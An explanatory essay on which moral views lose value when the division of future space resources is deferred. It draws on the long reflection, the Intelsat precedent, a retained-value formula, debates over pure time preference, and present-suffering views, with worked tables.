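# Value systems that lose out when the allocation of future resources is deferred

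## What deferral is and how to tell who loses by it

In discussions of humanity's long-run future, deferral means postponing the decision about which moral views control which resources. These resources are mostly in space. *How to Make the Future Better*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, says that the Sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth in sunlight, and that almost everything people will ever use lies outside the solar system. Proposals for deferral would leave these resources undivided until people know more about ethics.

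A value system, or view, is a set of moral beliefs about which outcomes are good. When resources are divided, each view is treated as a claimant, meaning that the people who hold it receive a share and spend it by the view's standards. Some claimants lose more than others by waiting. A person who gives equal weight to a benefit this century and the same benefit a thousand years from now can wait a long time and lose almost nothing, but a person who cares only about people now alive cannot, because those people will die.

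Writers on the long-run future have said little about this difference, or about dividing future resources at all. Aldred (2024), in *Long Reflection Reading List*, looked for work on how to divide the light cone (roughly, the part of the universe that people could still reach) and found no real discussion. Anyone who wants to know what is lost by delay has to piece it together from work on time preference, population ethics and moral uncertainty. The formula and worked figures below are illustrations pieced together in this way, and none of the writers cited proposed them.

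### Why anyone would wait

The case for waiting starts from moral uncertainty, which means not knowing which moral view is right. The philosopher William MacAskill gave the example of Aristotle in a 2018 interview, excerpted in MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020). Aristotle was brilliant, morally serious and ahead of his time on many issues, but he still thought slavery was justified because some people's good lives depended on it. People today probably hold beliefs just as bad without knowing which ones they are. The essay *For A Deep Reflection* (2026) argues that settlers a few hundred years ago might have spread slavery across the galaxy, and that settlers today might spread factory farming.

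Careful people also disagree about the ideal future. On the total view, the best outcome has the greatest sum of wellbeing, so adding happy lives is good. On critical-level views, a life adds value only to the extent that its wellbeing exceeds some threshold, and subtracts value if it falls short. If the threshold is 2, a trillion lives at a wellbeing of 1 are a gain of a trillion on the total view and a loss of a trillion on the critical-level view. That is why *For A Deep Reflection* treats nearly all the value at stake as depending on the choice of theory.

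Such errors matter more if nobody can undo them. *Space governance*, a profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes self-replicating probes that could settle most of the places anyone will ever settle, all launched within a short period and carrying whatever values and rules their makers chose. A race between separate groups of settlers would also make it harder for humanity to agree to pause and think. In an earlier case of dividing territory before learning about it, recounted in *carving up the future*, Spain and Portugal negotiated a treaty partitioning the Americas within 15 months of Columbus's return. They had no maps and only the accounts of one voyage to the Caribbean, and the treaty is why Brazilians speak Portuguese. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) expects decisions of this kind, including property claims in space, to come in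 rapid succession if AI compresses a century of technological progress into less than a decade.

The best-known proposal for waiting is the long reflection. The philosopher Toby Ord described it in *The Precipice* (2020) as a stage that begins once humanity has made itself safe from catastrophe and can take its time deciding what to do with its future. In the passages that MichaelA reproduces, Ord says most of life would go on, much as it did during the Renaissance. People would need enough confidence in the broad shape of their aim before each bold step that they might be unable to reverse, but they would not have to finish moral philosophy first. MacAskill's version has perhaps ten billion people debating the question of value for 10,000 years, and allows that they may never agree. In that case, the postponed division of resources among views would take place at the end of the reflection,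 and part of civilisation might go to art and flourishing and other large parts to pure bliss.

Estimates of how long this would take vary widely. The entry *Long reflection*, on a wiki run by the effective altruism community, collects figures from "centuries (or more)" to perhaps a million years. *For A Deep Reflection* suggests that AI systems might do more of the intellectual work in a few years than humans could in a thousand.

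MacAskill defends the long version on the grounds that 10,000 years is nothing compared with the billions of years humanity may last. The wait would be only a thousandth of one percent of a billion years, but that fraction shows how much the wait matters only on a time-neutral view, which gives equal weight to equal benefits at all dates. This standard argument for patience therefore already assumes a patient view. Someone who discounts later benefits by even 0.1% a year gives a benefit 10,000 years away less than a twenty-thousandth of the weight of the same benefit today.

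Two other objections to the long reflection affect how much is lost by waiting. Larks (2022), in *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, argues that a pause in growth and settlement could make people worse at thinking. Commerce and engineering reward those who understand the world, but in a static economy groups can get ahead mainly at each other's expense, and they use moral propaganda to do it. If that is right, views that lose by delay would do so without the gain in knowledge that delay was meant to bring. The entry *Long reflection* reports a different worry, that removing nearly all existential risk would require large, irreversible decisions about space, global governance and human enhancement. Some resources would then be divided before the reflection began.

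People whose main goal is to prevent very bad futures often hear that they should welcome delay, since wiser descendants can always decide not to settle space. Lukas Gloor, in an essay that MichaelA quotes at length, replies that most expected suffering lies in futures where events pass a point of no return and careful, compassionate people never get control. An orderly wait therefore helps people with this goal in the scenario where they need help least. His reply is good, but it concerns whether an orderly wait will happen at all, and the calculations below assume that it will.

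### Temporary rules and the Intelsat precedent

The most concrete proposals for deferral come from Forethought. Its *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) is about lock-in, the point at which some distribution of power, values or institutions becomes effectively permanent. It lists deliberate postponement as one way to improve the long-run future, and gives two examples that concern resources: an explicit temporary ban on settling or acquiring anything beyond Earth, and reauthorization clauses in major treaties, especially those on space resources and the rights of digital beings. A reauthorization clause makes a law lapse unless legislators or governments renew it.

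Forethought's earlier essay describes possible restrictions in more detail. Governments could ban the ownership or use of certain types or quantities of space resources, require multilateral approval before anyone claims them, or settle for non-binding agreements and norms. The restrictions could start only when the space economy reaches, say, 1% of the size of Earth's. A future treaty could require international agreement before anyone travels beyond the solar system. The essay suggests 20 years as a natural period for reauthorization, close to the 19 years after which Thomas Jefferson thought every law should expire. It also mentions measuring the period by the amount of computation done instead of by calendar time.

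The main historical example is Intelsat, the international body that built the first global communications satellite network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) covers its early history. In 1964 the United States, European nations, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements that gave the US 60.1% of the votes and guaranteed that its share would never fall below 50.5%. They also obliged the US to convene talks on permanent terms, which opened in 1969. The definitive agreements took effect in 1973 and capped the American vote at 40%. Both sides had reason to accept interim terms first. The Americans cared most about early choices, such as which type of satellite to build, and the Europeans expected to bargain from a stronger position once the American technical lead had narrowed.

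Intelsat is a weaker precedent for a ban on acquiring space resources than it first appears, because its members used the satellite network while the final rules were still pending. Its first satellite flew in 1965, and the network covered every continent by 1969, four years before the permanent terms came into force. Under a ban on acquisition, nobody uses the resources in the meantime. This difference is most of what matters to an impatient claimant, though a patient one may hardly notice it.

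A later essay, Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), considers an arrangement closer to Intelsat's. An initial deal covers only resources likely to be useful within about 20 years, and the parties commit to negotiate again near the end of that period. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 worked somewhat like this. It provided for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories did not know what Antarctica's resources would be worth. The essay cautions that whichever party has grown stronger by the renegotiation date can dictate the new terms, and that parties may race to gain that position before then. It also argues partly against deferral in general, because waiting eliminates some mutually beneficial bargains that are possible only while the parties remain uncertain.

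### Escrow and tranches

In commerce, escrow means that a third party holds money or property until both sides have met agreed terms. An escrow for future resources locks them away until a set date or until a condition is met, such as a supermajority vote or a finding by some agreed procedure that moral inquiry has gone far enough. Forethought points out, in discussing private bargains, that escrow cannot hold wealth that nobody has yet. No custodian can take possession of a distant galaxy, so for most of space, escrow would have to consist of a ban on taking the resources and a rule for who may take them later.

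An escrow can release resources in tranches, which are portions with separate release dates. An early release is a tranche that some or all views receive before anyone has settled the main division. The closest thing to a published tranche scheme appears in the debate over *AI 2040*, a scenario that AI Futures Project offers as a recommendation, not a prediction. A critical essay, *contra ai 2040 on permanent inequality*, reports that AI Futures Project floated the idea of releasing 10% of resources immediately, another 10% after a hundred years, a third 10% after a thousand, and further portions later still. The essay itself proposes releasing resources by distance, with everything within 1,000 light-years allocated now and each further shell of 1,000 light-years left to some later competition or civic process.

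The two schedules differ more than they seem to. If resources were spread evenly through space, the second shell would hold seven times as much as the first, and the third 19 times as much, because volume grows with the cube of distance. Allocating space in equal steps outward would therefore leave nearly everything to the later rounds. The percentage scheme would have allocated 20% of the total after a century. Neither schedule specifies which views should come first, and both arose from a concern with inequality between people, not between moral views.

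### Measuring the cost of a wait

Retained value is what a delayed share is worth to a view, as a fraction of what the same share would be worth to it today. After a wait of T years it is

retained value = G × D × O

G is the size of the pool at T relative to its size today. D is the weight of a benefit at T under the view, relative to the same benefit now. O is the good a unit of resources can do at T relative to the good it could do now, by the view's standards and before any discount for the date. A retained value of 1 means the view loses nothing by waiting, and 0.4 means it loses 60%.

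If a view has a fraction s of a pool of P units, and each unit does an amount of good g, its share is worth s × P × g today. At T, the same fraction yields s × G × P units, each of which does O × g of good, and the view weights the result by D. Dividing the later value by today's value cancels s, P and g, leaving G × O × D.

They cancel only if value is proportional to resources, so that twice the resources do twice the good. This isn't true on every view. Forethought discusses a bounded form of utilitarianism, in which the value of total wellbeing levels off towards a ceiling. For a view already near its ceiling, losing half the pool would matter little, and the formula would overstate both the harm of a shrinking pool and the benefit of a growing one. The same essay considers a reason to expect proportional values to matter most when the pool is very large. Returns diminish quickly for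 spending on oneself but slowly, if at all, for spending on moral goals, so very rich people with even a weak moral motive would put nearly all their additional wealth into moral goals. The essay does not conclude that those goals would be good, but they need not be for this analysis, since retained value takes each view's standards as given.

Each factor in the formula corresponds to one way of losing by delay:

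- Later goods may weigh less. This lowers D, and it happens to views with pure time preference, which give a benefit less weight only because it comes later.
- The beneficiaries may disappear. People whom a view aims to help can die before the release, which lowers O even if the view does not discount at all.
- The pool may shrink. Enforcement costs money, someone may break the lock and take part of the contents, and the expansion of the universe slowly carries galaxies out of reach. This lowers G for every view at once.

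The factors can also rise. Suppose a view discounts at 2% a year and the wait is 50 years. D is then 1/1.02^50, or about 0.37, so the view retains 37% of the value of its share if the pool and its usefulness stay the same. If the pool grows by 2% a year, G reaches about 2.69, which offsets the discount. Better knowledge can raise O. Fifty years of research could find ways to make people happy or relieve pain using far fewer resources. If a unit of resources did 2.69 times as much good by then, that would offset the discount even if the pool had not grown. Some goods may be unavailable until further thinking has revealed them. *For A Deep Reflection* gives the example of digital minds that are capable of great joy but so strange that few people today would think to create them.

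These gains are only partly due to escrow. The formula compares a delayed share with one that its holders use immediately, but holders who received their share today could also invest it and wait. A patient view with a retained value of 3 might have reached 3 without escrow. Escrow makes waiting compulsory, which mostly hurts only those who would have chosen not to wait.

### Losing by delay and losing by verdict

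A view can also do badly because people reflect, find its arguments weak and give it a smaller share. The retained-value formula leaves out this loss by verdict because it holds the share fixed. Multiplying retained value by the ratio of the new share to the old one accounts for it. If a time-neutral view's share falls from 20 units to 10 in an unchanged pool, the view ends with half of what it would have had, entirely because of the verdict.

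Supporters of deferral intend losses by verdict, because they want better-informed people to move resources away from mistaken views. A loss by delay is not evidence that a view is mistaken, since it happens whether or not the view's arguments hold up. Suppose that 50 years of reflection double the share held by the view that discounts at 2% a year, from 20 units to 40, while the total pool stays constant. By its own discounting, those 40 units are worth only 74% as much as 20 units at the start. It would need nearly 54 units to break even.

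The problem is worse for a view about people now alive, because many of them may be dead by the time the view is judged correct, and no share of resources can help them then. Waiting to find out whether such a view is correct therefore partly decides against it. Whether the loss is unfair is a separate question from how large it is.

### A running example

Suppose five views each have a claim to 20 units of a 100-unit pool, and an escrow holds the whole pool for 50 years. That is far shorter than most versions of the long reflection, but more than twice the 20-year renewal period that Forethought suggests. Someone aged 40 at the start would be 90 at the end, if still alive.

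| View | What it counts as good | Units | Factor the wait mainly threatens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time-neutral | Benefits at any date, weighted equally | 20 | G |
| Discounting | Benefits at any date, with weight falling by 2% a year | 20 | D |
| Present-suffering | Relief of the suffering that exists now | 20 | O |
| Existing-people | Benefits to people already alive | 20 | O |
| Early-lives | New happy lives, the sooner the better | 20 | D or O, depending on why "sooner" matters |

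The existing-people view is a person-affecting view, meaning that outcomes matter through their effects on particular people. On the early-lives view, as on the total view, adding happy lives is good, but it also matters when those lives begin.

The baseline for measuring loss in this example is immediate equal division, in which each view receives its 20 units today and uses them. In an interview excerpted by MichaelA, MacAskill imagines a similar division among people instead of views, with the universe split into ten billion equal parts, one for each person alive, and the owners free to trade. MacAskill thought the outcome would be fairly good, but that this was perhaps not the best process because many of the owners might miss a correct moral answer if there is one.

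Equal division is a convenient baseline because it isolates the effect of time, but without an escrow the likelier outcome may be a scramble, or a division that follows existing wealth, which *contra ai 2040 on permanent inequality* objects to in *AI 2040*. A view with few rich or powerful supporters might get 2 units in a scramble. If an escrow later gave it 20 units, and its retained value were 0.37, those would be worth about 7.4 immediate units, so impatient views do not always have reason to oppose deferral.

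A view can lose in two senses against the equal baseline. Its loss is absolute if its retained value is below 1, which means that by its own standards it would have done better with its share today. Its loss is relative if it retains less than other views do. Suppose the locked pool grows fourfold over the 50 years, or about 2.8% a year, and O stays at 1 for both the time-neutral and the discounting view. The time-neutral view then retains 4 and the discounting view about 1.5. Neither has an absolute loss, but the discounting view has a relative one, with the same ratio of 0.37 to 1 as if the pool had not grown. Growth can offset an absolute loss but not a relative one, because G is the same for every view and cancels out when two views are compared.

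Each retained value is a fraction measured by one view's own standards, and 0.37 against 1 means that the discounting view keeps a smaller share of what it could have had. The two views have no common measure of good, so the comparison does not mean that the discounting view loses a greater amount of good.

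## Views that discount the future

The discounting view in the running example retains 37% of its share after 50 years because it gives a benefit about 2% less weight for each year of delay. Economists routinely use rates like this, but they often combine several reasons for discounting into one number. Some of those reasons are facts about the future that also affect a time-neutral view, so the first step is to separate the reasons.

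### Four reasons to discount

The standard formula goes back to a 1928 paper by Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician. Greaves (2017), in *Discounting for Public Policy*, presents it as the yearly return that an investment must beat in order to make the world better overall:

r = δ + ηg

Here δ is the rate of pure time preference, g is the yearly growth of consumption per person, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. When η is 1, an extra unit does half as much good for someone who already consumes twice as much.

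The ηg term accounts for growing wealth. If consumption grows by 2% a year for 50 years and η is 1, people end up 2.69 times as rich, and an extra unit of consumption does 37% as much good as it does today. A time-neutral view that planned to spend its share on raising consumption would lose as much from this growth as the discounting view loses from its 2% time preference. In the retained-value formula, this loss lowers O, the good a unit can do. Holders of either view can avoid some of the loss by spending on things that stay as valuable as people get richer, such as the relief of severe pain.

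Another reason to discount the future is the risk that the benefit never arrives. In his 2006 review of climate policy, the economist Nicholas Stern rejected pure time preference and set δ at 0.1% a year only to account for the chance of human extinction. At that rate, there is a 95% chance that people will still exist after 50 years to receive a share. The risk lowers the expected pool of resources, so it affects every view equally.

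The share that a view keeps depends on which discount rate goes into D, the weight that the view gives to later benefits. Stern's main critic, William Nordhaus, used an overall rate of 5%, of which 1.5% was pure time preference. A view like his would keep 9% of its share after 50 years if D used the full 5%, but just under half if D used only the 1.5%. Tarsney (2017), in *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?*, argues that a single rate is misleading in climate policy, and it is misleading here too.

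The remaining reason is partiality, which, like pure time preference, is part of the moral view itself. Mogensen (2022), in *The only ethical argument for positive δ?*, calls one form of it discounting for kinship. Common-sense morality allows us to favour the next generation, who are our children, nephews and nieces, and to favour each later generation a little less. The discount depends on how closely people are related to us, and when they live matters only as a proxy for that.

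Kinship gives no individual a reason to care more about nearer strangers than about later ones, but Mogensen argues that it may give humanity as a whole a reason to favour the next generation. Suppose three people are drowning, two mothers can together save exactly two of them, and each mother has one child among the three. Together the mothers have most reason to save both children, though neither has any special reason to save the other's child. Everyone now alive may together have a similar reason to favour the next generation, since all later people descend from present humanity. The argument could apply to a worldwide decision about whether to defer at all. It applies much less to a single claimant, because the holders of one view are only part of humanity. Kinship makes deferral a loss for them only on the portion of their share that they would have spent on their own families.

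### The argument from shared burdens

Nearly all philosophers who have written about pure time preference reject it. *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations* (Lloyd 2021) defends a version called Robust Temporalism, which holds that nearness in time always strengthens certain duties, including the duty to save lives. On this view, people are sometimes required, not just permitted, to save fewer people sooner rather than more people later.

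The argument starts from a case in which a woman will spend the rest of her life in a bunker with two missile launchers. One missile will destroy a town of 5,000 people in five days, and the other will destroy a town of 6,000 in 70 years. She can disarm only one. Many people Lloyd has discussed the case with have the intuition that she should save the 5,000.

Ramsey blamed pure time preference on a weak imagination, and there is evidence that people imagine their own future pleasures and pains as less intense than present ones. Lloyd replies that this explains impatience about one's own life much better than it explains the bunker case. Picturing 5,000 strangers today is about as hard as picturing 6,000 strangers in 70 years, particularly if we assume the two towns will be very similar.

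The next premise is that nearness in time can strengthen a duty, as family, friendship and nationality do on many accounts. Lloyd uses the term "region of moral concern" for the part of space and time that a person can still affect. The woman in the bunker and the residents of the first town can both still affect the next 70 years, but the residents of the second town can't by the time the second missile fires. The woman therefore shares a moral burden with the first town that she doesn't share with the second, and Lloyd argues that sharing it creates a special obligation.

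A common objection is that distance in space doesn't matter morally, so distance in time shouldn't either. Lloyd's geometric answer is that no influence travels faster than light, so if the woman can reach someone at a given date, everything that person can affect from then on also lies within the region she can affect. The size of the overlap between their regions therefore depends on the date at which she could save the person, but not on where the person lives.

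This argument applies only to beneficiaries who are moral agents, since only moral agents carry moral burdens. It therefore gives people who would use their share of resources to help animals no reason to discount the future.

### The argument from fair shares of care

Beard and Kaczmarek, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, think Lloyd has picked the wrong relation. Any two people alive today might have owned slaves, and would then have shared a duty of reparation that future people could not share. It would be absurd, they argue, if this merely possible guilt strengthened what the two owe each other. They keep Lloyd's observation that causes run only forwards in time and build a different argument on it:

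- Only people alive now can help people alive now, but both present and future people can help future people.
- Everyone should receive an equal amount of care. This differs from a rule that each person must care equally about everyone.
- If each person did care equally about everyone, future people would receive more care in total, because more people could provide it.
- Present people should therefore care somewhat more about one another.

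Beard and Kaczmarek give the example of a mining accident that leaves injured miners in two shafts, A and B. People can pass through the tunnel between the shafts only from A to B, so miners in A can help in either shaft, but miners in B can help only in B. Beard and Kaczmarek conclude that the miners in A should give priority to the injured in A, though all the lives are equally valuable.

Beard and Kaczmarek also argue that a rule that always followed efficiency would put most of the burden on the earliest people. Because investments grow, it is often cheaper for early people to help later ones than for later people to help themselves. The economist Kenneth Arrow calculated that, on certain assumptions, people with no time preference should save more than two thirds of their income. As a test of fairness, Beard and Kaczmarek propose that present people should bear a cost for the future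 only if the benefits exceed that cost plus the interest it would have earned at the long-term rate.

If that test were applied to an escrow, supporters of deferral could ask present people to wait only if the locked pool grew faster than ordinary investments. But the argument relies on later people having plenty of helpers and resources of their own. That assumption is reasonable for a growing economy but doubtful for a one-time division of space, where early claimants could use up what later people would have needed. Beard and Kaczmarek also leave open what follows if future people could help one another but won't.

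### The case for neutrality

Henry Sidgwick and Ramsey treated equal weight for all dates as close to an axiom. In Greaves's example, curing a headache is worth the same in any year, if everything else about the patient is the same. Ramsey called pure time preference "ethically indefensible", but Beard and Kaczmarek find a different attitude in a piece published in 1931, where he remarked that the death of the universe is so far off that "its present value at compound discount is almost nothing". Derek Parfit allowed that remoteness in time roughly tracks other facts that matter morally, but he thought the match was so rough that people should abandon the discount rate.

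Greaves also reports an argument from the economist Tyler Cowen. Suppose Sarah could live either in this century or in the next, and would be slightly better off in the next, while nobody else's wellbeing would change. The later life seems plainly better, since it is better for Sarah and worse for no one, but a positive rate of pure time preference can rank it as worse. Cowen and Parfit also replied to Arrow that future wellbeing can count equally without anyone having a duty to maximise the total, because morality can limit how much it demands of people.

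The Sarah case doesn't refute Lloyd's position, because the position is about duties and the case is about which outcome is better. Mogensen answers the appeal to impartiality in a similar way, by pointing out that a man who cares more about his wife than about strangers doesn't think strangers have a lower moral status. These replies defend discounting what people owe one another, but they give much less support to the claim that a benefit is worth less simply because it comes later. The neutral side has the better arguments on that point, but discounters still have a claim on the resources.

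If a 2% annual discount applies to the past as well as the future, a death 100 years ago was about seven times as bad as a death today, which is absurd. Discounters can avoid this by discounting only what lies ahead of them, but then their judgments change as time passes. Today's holders would value a share held in escrow for 50 years at 37% of what it would be worth if released now. Their successors at the release date, if they gave past and present equal weight, would judge that nothing had been lost by waiting, provided the pool had kept its size.

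### What rates do to a 50-year wait

If the pool of resources stays constant, a 50-year delay reduces the value of a share to 61% of its original value at a discount rate of 1% a year, 37% at 2% and 23% at 3%. With continuous compounding, as in Greaves's formula, exp(−rt), the figure at 3% is 22%.

People's actual discount rates are hard to estimate. Someone who only just prefers saving the 5,000 in the bunker case must discount at about 0.26% a year, which leaves 88% of the value after 50 years. Lloyd also discusses a 2003 survey by Shane Frederick, in which the median respondent thought a programme would have to save 324 lives in 100 years to match one that saved 100 lives now. That implies a rate of about 1.2% a year, which leaves 56% after 50 years. Some respondents may have doubted that a programme would still work after a century, and 64% of all respondents called a death next year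 and a death in 100 years equally bad. Lloyd replies that people can think two deaths equally bad but one more urgent to prevent.

Experiments on personal choices give far higher discount rates. According to *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), a meta-analysis found a mean of about 33% a year, at which a share would keep less than a millionth of its value after 50 years. These experiments measure how people trade off their own rewards over short periods, so their results shouldn't be taken as the discount rate of a moral view. *Meta-emulation* (2025) distinguishes them from surveys in which experts recommended rates for long-run public decisions. The recommended rates were lower than those usually used in studies of the cost of carbon emissions.

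Growth in the pool works against the discount. If the pool grows at a yearly rate p and O stays at 1,

retained value = ((1 + p) / (1 + δ))^T

When p equals δ, the fraction is 1 and the view loses nothing, however long the wait. After 50 years the results are:

| Discount rate | Constant pool | Pool grows 1% a year | Pool grows 2% a year | Pool grows 3% a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 61% | 100% | 164% | 267% |
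| 2% | 37% | 61% | 100% | 163% |
| 3% | 23% | 38% | 61% | 100% |

A view that discounts at 2% therefore gains by its own standards if the pool grows at 3%, at least compared with using its share immediately. (Discounting can favour waiting for other reasons too, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom found in 2026 in a case about people already alive.)

The break-even rate is higher for a view that would spend its share on consumption by people who are getting richer. O then falls by about ηg a year, so the pool has to grow by roughly δ + ηg a year, which is Ramsey's r. If time preference (δ) is 2%, consumption growth (g) is 2% and η is 1, the break-even rate is about 4%.

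Growth can't keep up with a constant discount rate forever. At a discount rate of 2% a year, a pool of resources would have to grow by a factor of about 10^86 to offset a 10,000-year delay for reflection, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. If the pool grew a billionfold, that could offset a delay of at most about 1,050 years at 2%, or about 20,700 years at 0.1%.

### Rates that decline

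So far the discount rate has been constant, which makes D fall exponentially. *The Paradox of Doom* notes that a hyperbolic curve, on which the yearly rate falls as the delay gets longer, probably describes people's behaviour better. The philosophers who defend discounting don't favour a constant rate either. Lloyd points out that under any constant rate, people ought to save one life today instead of a billion lives at some sufficiently remote date. Lloyd finds this unbelievable and concludes that D must level off above zero, because a general duty to save people remains after any special obligation has faded.

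Mogensen argues that family ties add to the concern people owe everyone, so no descendant should count for less than a stranger living now. A constant discount rate of 1.5% a year over 500 years breaks this rule unless a person alive today may count for more than 1,710 living strangers, which Mogensen considers excessive clan loyalty. He suggests that the weight given to future people should never drop below about 1/500. Lloyd thinks the minimum might plausibly be lower, because saving one person from dying tomorrow may be more pressing than saving 500 people in a million years.

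The table compares three views, with the pool held constant. Each view's discount rate starts at or very near 2% a year. In the middle column, D = 0.002 + 0.998/1.02^T, and in the hyperbolic column, D = 1/(1 + 0.02T).

| Wait | Constant 2% | Levelling off at 1/500 | Hyperbolic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 years | 37% | 37% | 50% |
| 500 years | 0.005% | 0.2% | 9% |
| 10,000 years | Practically nothing | 0.2% | 0.5% |

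Over 50 years a floor makes almost no difference, so discounters of the kind that Lloyd and Mogensen defend could still lose most of their share's value. After a few centuries, further delay reduces that value very little. If the pool grew 500-fold, at any pace, that would fully compensate a view with this floor for a wait of 10,000 years or a million, but no finite amount of growth could compensate a constant-rate view for every possible wait. Constant-rate views, whose losses in a long reflection have no limit, also have the fewest philosophical defenders.

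Uncertainty about the right rate has a similar effect. Suppose the holders of a view divide their confidence equally between rates of 1% and 3%, and average the two discount factors. Their effective rate is about 1.8% a year for a 50-year wait but 1.1% for a 500-year wait, because the 3% possibility contributes less and less to the average. The economist Martin Weitzman made this argument and applied it to the opinions of 2,160 economists. *The Weitzman Premium on the Social Cost of Carbon* (2025) explains that the rate declines faster when opinions are more spread out. When several views with different rates have to share one pool, averaging is not enough, and an efficient division gives the impatient views more at first.

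Unlike constant discount rates, declining rates can reverse a person's preferences without any new information. Suppose an escrow is due to open in 1,000 years, and someone proposes a 50-year extension during which the pool would grow by 1% a year. For a hyperbolic discounter today, the extension lowers the weight of the release by less than 5% and enlarges the pool by 64%, so it is well worth accepting. In year 1,000, the same extension would halve the weight, so a discounter using the same formula would be about 18% worse off for accepting it.

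Some philosophers take such reversals as a sign of irrationality, but Lloyd compares them to the changing obligations of a man who is married to an archaeologist and knows he will one day be widowed and marry a cancer researcher. He has reason now to tie his charitable foundation permanently to a museum of his first wife's discoveries, even though he will later have reason to fund cancer research instead. Mogensen adds that it makes little sense to demand consistency over time from a society, because each generation consists of different people. In *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias*, Greene is sympathetic to the philosopher Craig Callender's claim that if discounting is rational at all, declining rates are rational too. Greene accepts the claim only in this conditional form, since time-neutralists reject both discounting and declining rates.

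This reversal matters for an escrow because people with a declining discount rate may readily agree today to lock it for many centuries, and their successors may vote to open it as soon as they can. The people agreeing today would then have reason to want a lock that their successors could not open, but a clause requiring renewal every 20 years would prevent such a lock.

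## Views that put present suffering first

The present-suffering view in the running example doesn't discount, but waiting lowers O, the good that a unit of resources can do. After 50 years, most people who were suffering at the start will have died or have few years left, and nearly all the farmed animals will be dead.

### Three positions that are easy to confuse

People who say that suffering should come first may mean different things:

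- On the present-suffering view, those who are suffering now have a special claim to help because they are suffering now.
- On suffering-focused views, suffering matters more than happiness, whenever it happens. The best-known example is negative utilitarianism. In its absolute form only suffering counts, and in weaker forms happiness also counts, but it takes a lot of happiness to make up for a little suffering.
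- On prioritarianism, a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is.

Today these positions often support the same actions, such as helping the poorest people, but they can support different actions when help could arrive at different dates. Suppose a clinic can treat 100 people in severe pain today or, for the same money, 110 people in equally severe pain in 50 years. Someone with the present-suffering view would treat the 100, even if the later group numbered 1,000. A negative utilitarian would treat the 110 because that removes more suffering. A prioritarian would too, because both groups are equally badly off and the later one is larger.

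Prioritarians often express the value of an outcome as a sum in which a person's wellbeing w counts as f(w), where f rises more slowly as w increases. If f is the square root, raising someone from 1 to 4 adds 1 to the total, but raising someone from 100 to 103 adds only 0.15. The formula doesn't depend on dates, but prioritarians can still lose by waiting if the worst-off people become better off in the meantime, because the same gain in wellbeing then adds less to the total.

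Extreme poverty may not end during the wait. According to the World Bank's *Five facts about extreme poverty in the world in long time horizon*, it will fall little before 2030 and will probably rise by 2050 if current trends continue. Mahler, an economist at the Bank, cites projections in which the number of extremely poor people rises by 600 million. In that case, a prioritarian's share of resources would do at least as much good after the wait as before. These projections extend past trends, however, and a world rich enough to divide up space might already have ended poverty. On the present-suffering view, helping 600 million newly poor people would not make up for failing to help those who died during the wait.

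### How claims expire

On the present-suffering view, relief is owed to particular sufferers. If a person in pain dies during the escrow, relieving someone else's pain later doesn't make up for not having helped them, just as paying a stranger doesn't settle a debt to a friend. Discounters, by contrast, will accept later benefits if there are enough of them, so growth in the pool can compensate them for waiting.

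One defence of putting present suffering first is that a person in agony has a complaint against anyone who could help and doesn't, and helping more people later doesn't answer that complaint. Lloyd's argument from shared burdens is another defence, but it doesn't apply when the sufferers are farmed animals.

Critics can reply that people who suffer in 50 years will have equally good complaints, and that the present is not morally special. This is a strong reply to the view that present suffering is worse than later suffering, but a weaker one to the claim that people alive now have a particular duty to present sufferers. Beard and Kaczmarek point out that nobody else can help those sufferers.

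Delay also reduces what relief can do for those who survive the wait, because it can't undo the suffering they have already endured. Suppose everyone in a group suffers at a constant rate for a period of length L, and the members alive today are spread evenly across that period. After a wait of T, the fraction of their future suffering that relief can still prevent is

O = (1 − T/L)² for T less than L, and zero after that.

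One factor of (1 − T/L) is the fraction of the group still suffering. The other is the average time the remaining members have left, as a fraction of the original group's average.

The table applies this to people who are poor throughout a 60-year life and to chickens on farms. The chickens' lifespans come from *Egg production kills more animals than beef, pork, and lamb combined* (Rosado, 2026). Farmers usually slaughter meat chickens at five to seven weeks and laying hens before the age of two.

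| Wait | People poor for life (60 years) | Laying hens (2 years) | Meat chickens (6 weeks) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 weeks | Nearly 100% | 94% | 25% |
| 1 year | 97% | 25% | 0% |
| 20 years | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| 50 years | 3% | 0% | 0% |

A 20-year lock, the renewal period Forethought suggests, would lose more than half of what the share could do for the poor. For chickens, even a pause of a few months would be too long. The first column is only a rough guide because people move in and out of poverty, but more realistic assumptions would mostly shorten L and make the loss larger.

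People who hold the same view at the release date, however, would find new sufferers with claims of their own and could use the whole share to help them. But everyone who suffered and died during the 50 years would have gone without the help that the share could have bought.

### The number of claims and the cost of relief

The World Bank (2026) estimates that 824 million people lived in extreme poverty in 2024, on less than $3.00 a day at 2021 prices adjusted for purchasing power. It projects that their share of the world's population will fall only from 10.1% to 9.8% by 2026. Poverty is an imperfect measure of suffering, since some poor people are content and many richer people are in terrible pain, but it gives an idea of how many people need help.

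The number of animals is far larger. According to Our World in Data's *How many animals are factory-farmed?* (2023), about 23 billion land animals are on factory farms at any time, along with perhaps 111 billion farmed fish, though the fish estimate is very uncertain and ranges from 39 to 216 billion. Rosado finds that people slaughtered almost 90 billion land animals for meat in 2024, and that egg production killed another 14 billion. About half of these 14 billion were male chicks, most of them killed within hours of hatching. At these rates, people would kill about five trillion land animals during a 50-year escrow.

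Ending most extreme poverty would cost little compared with the resources of space. In *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?*, Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues (2025) use household surveys from 23 countries that contain half of the world's poor to estimate that cash transfers could cut the poverty rate in these countries from 12% to 1% for $170 billion a year. This is only 19% of the cost of a universal basic income. It is 5.5 times the corresponding reduction in the poverty gap (the total amount by which poor people fall short of the poverty line) because real programmes can't identify exactly who is poor and by how much.

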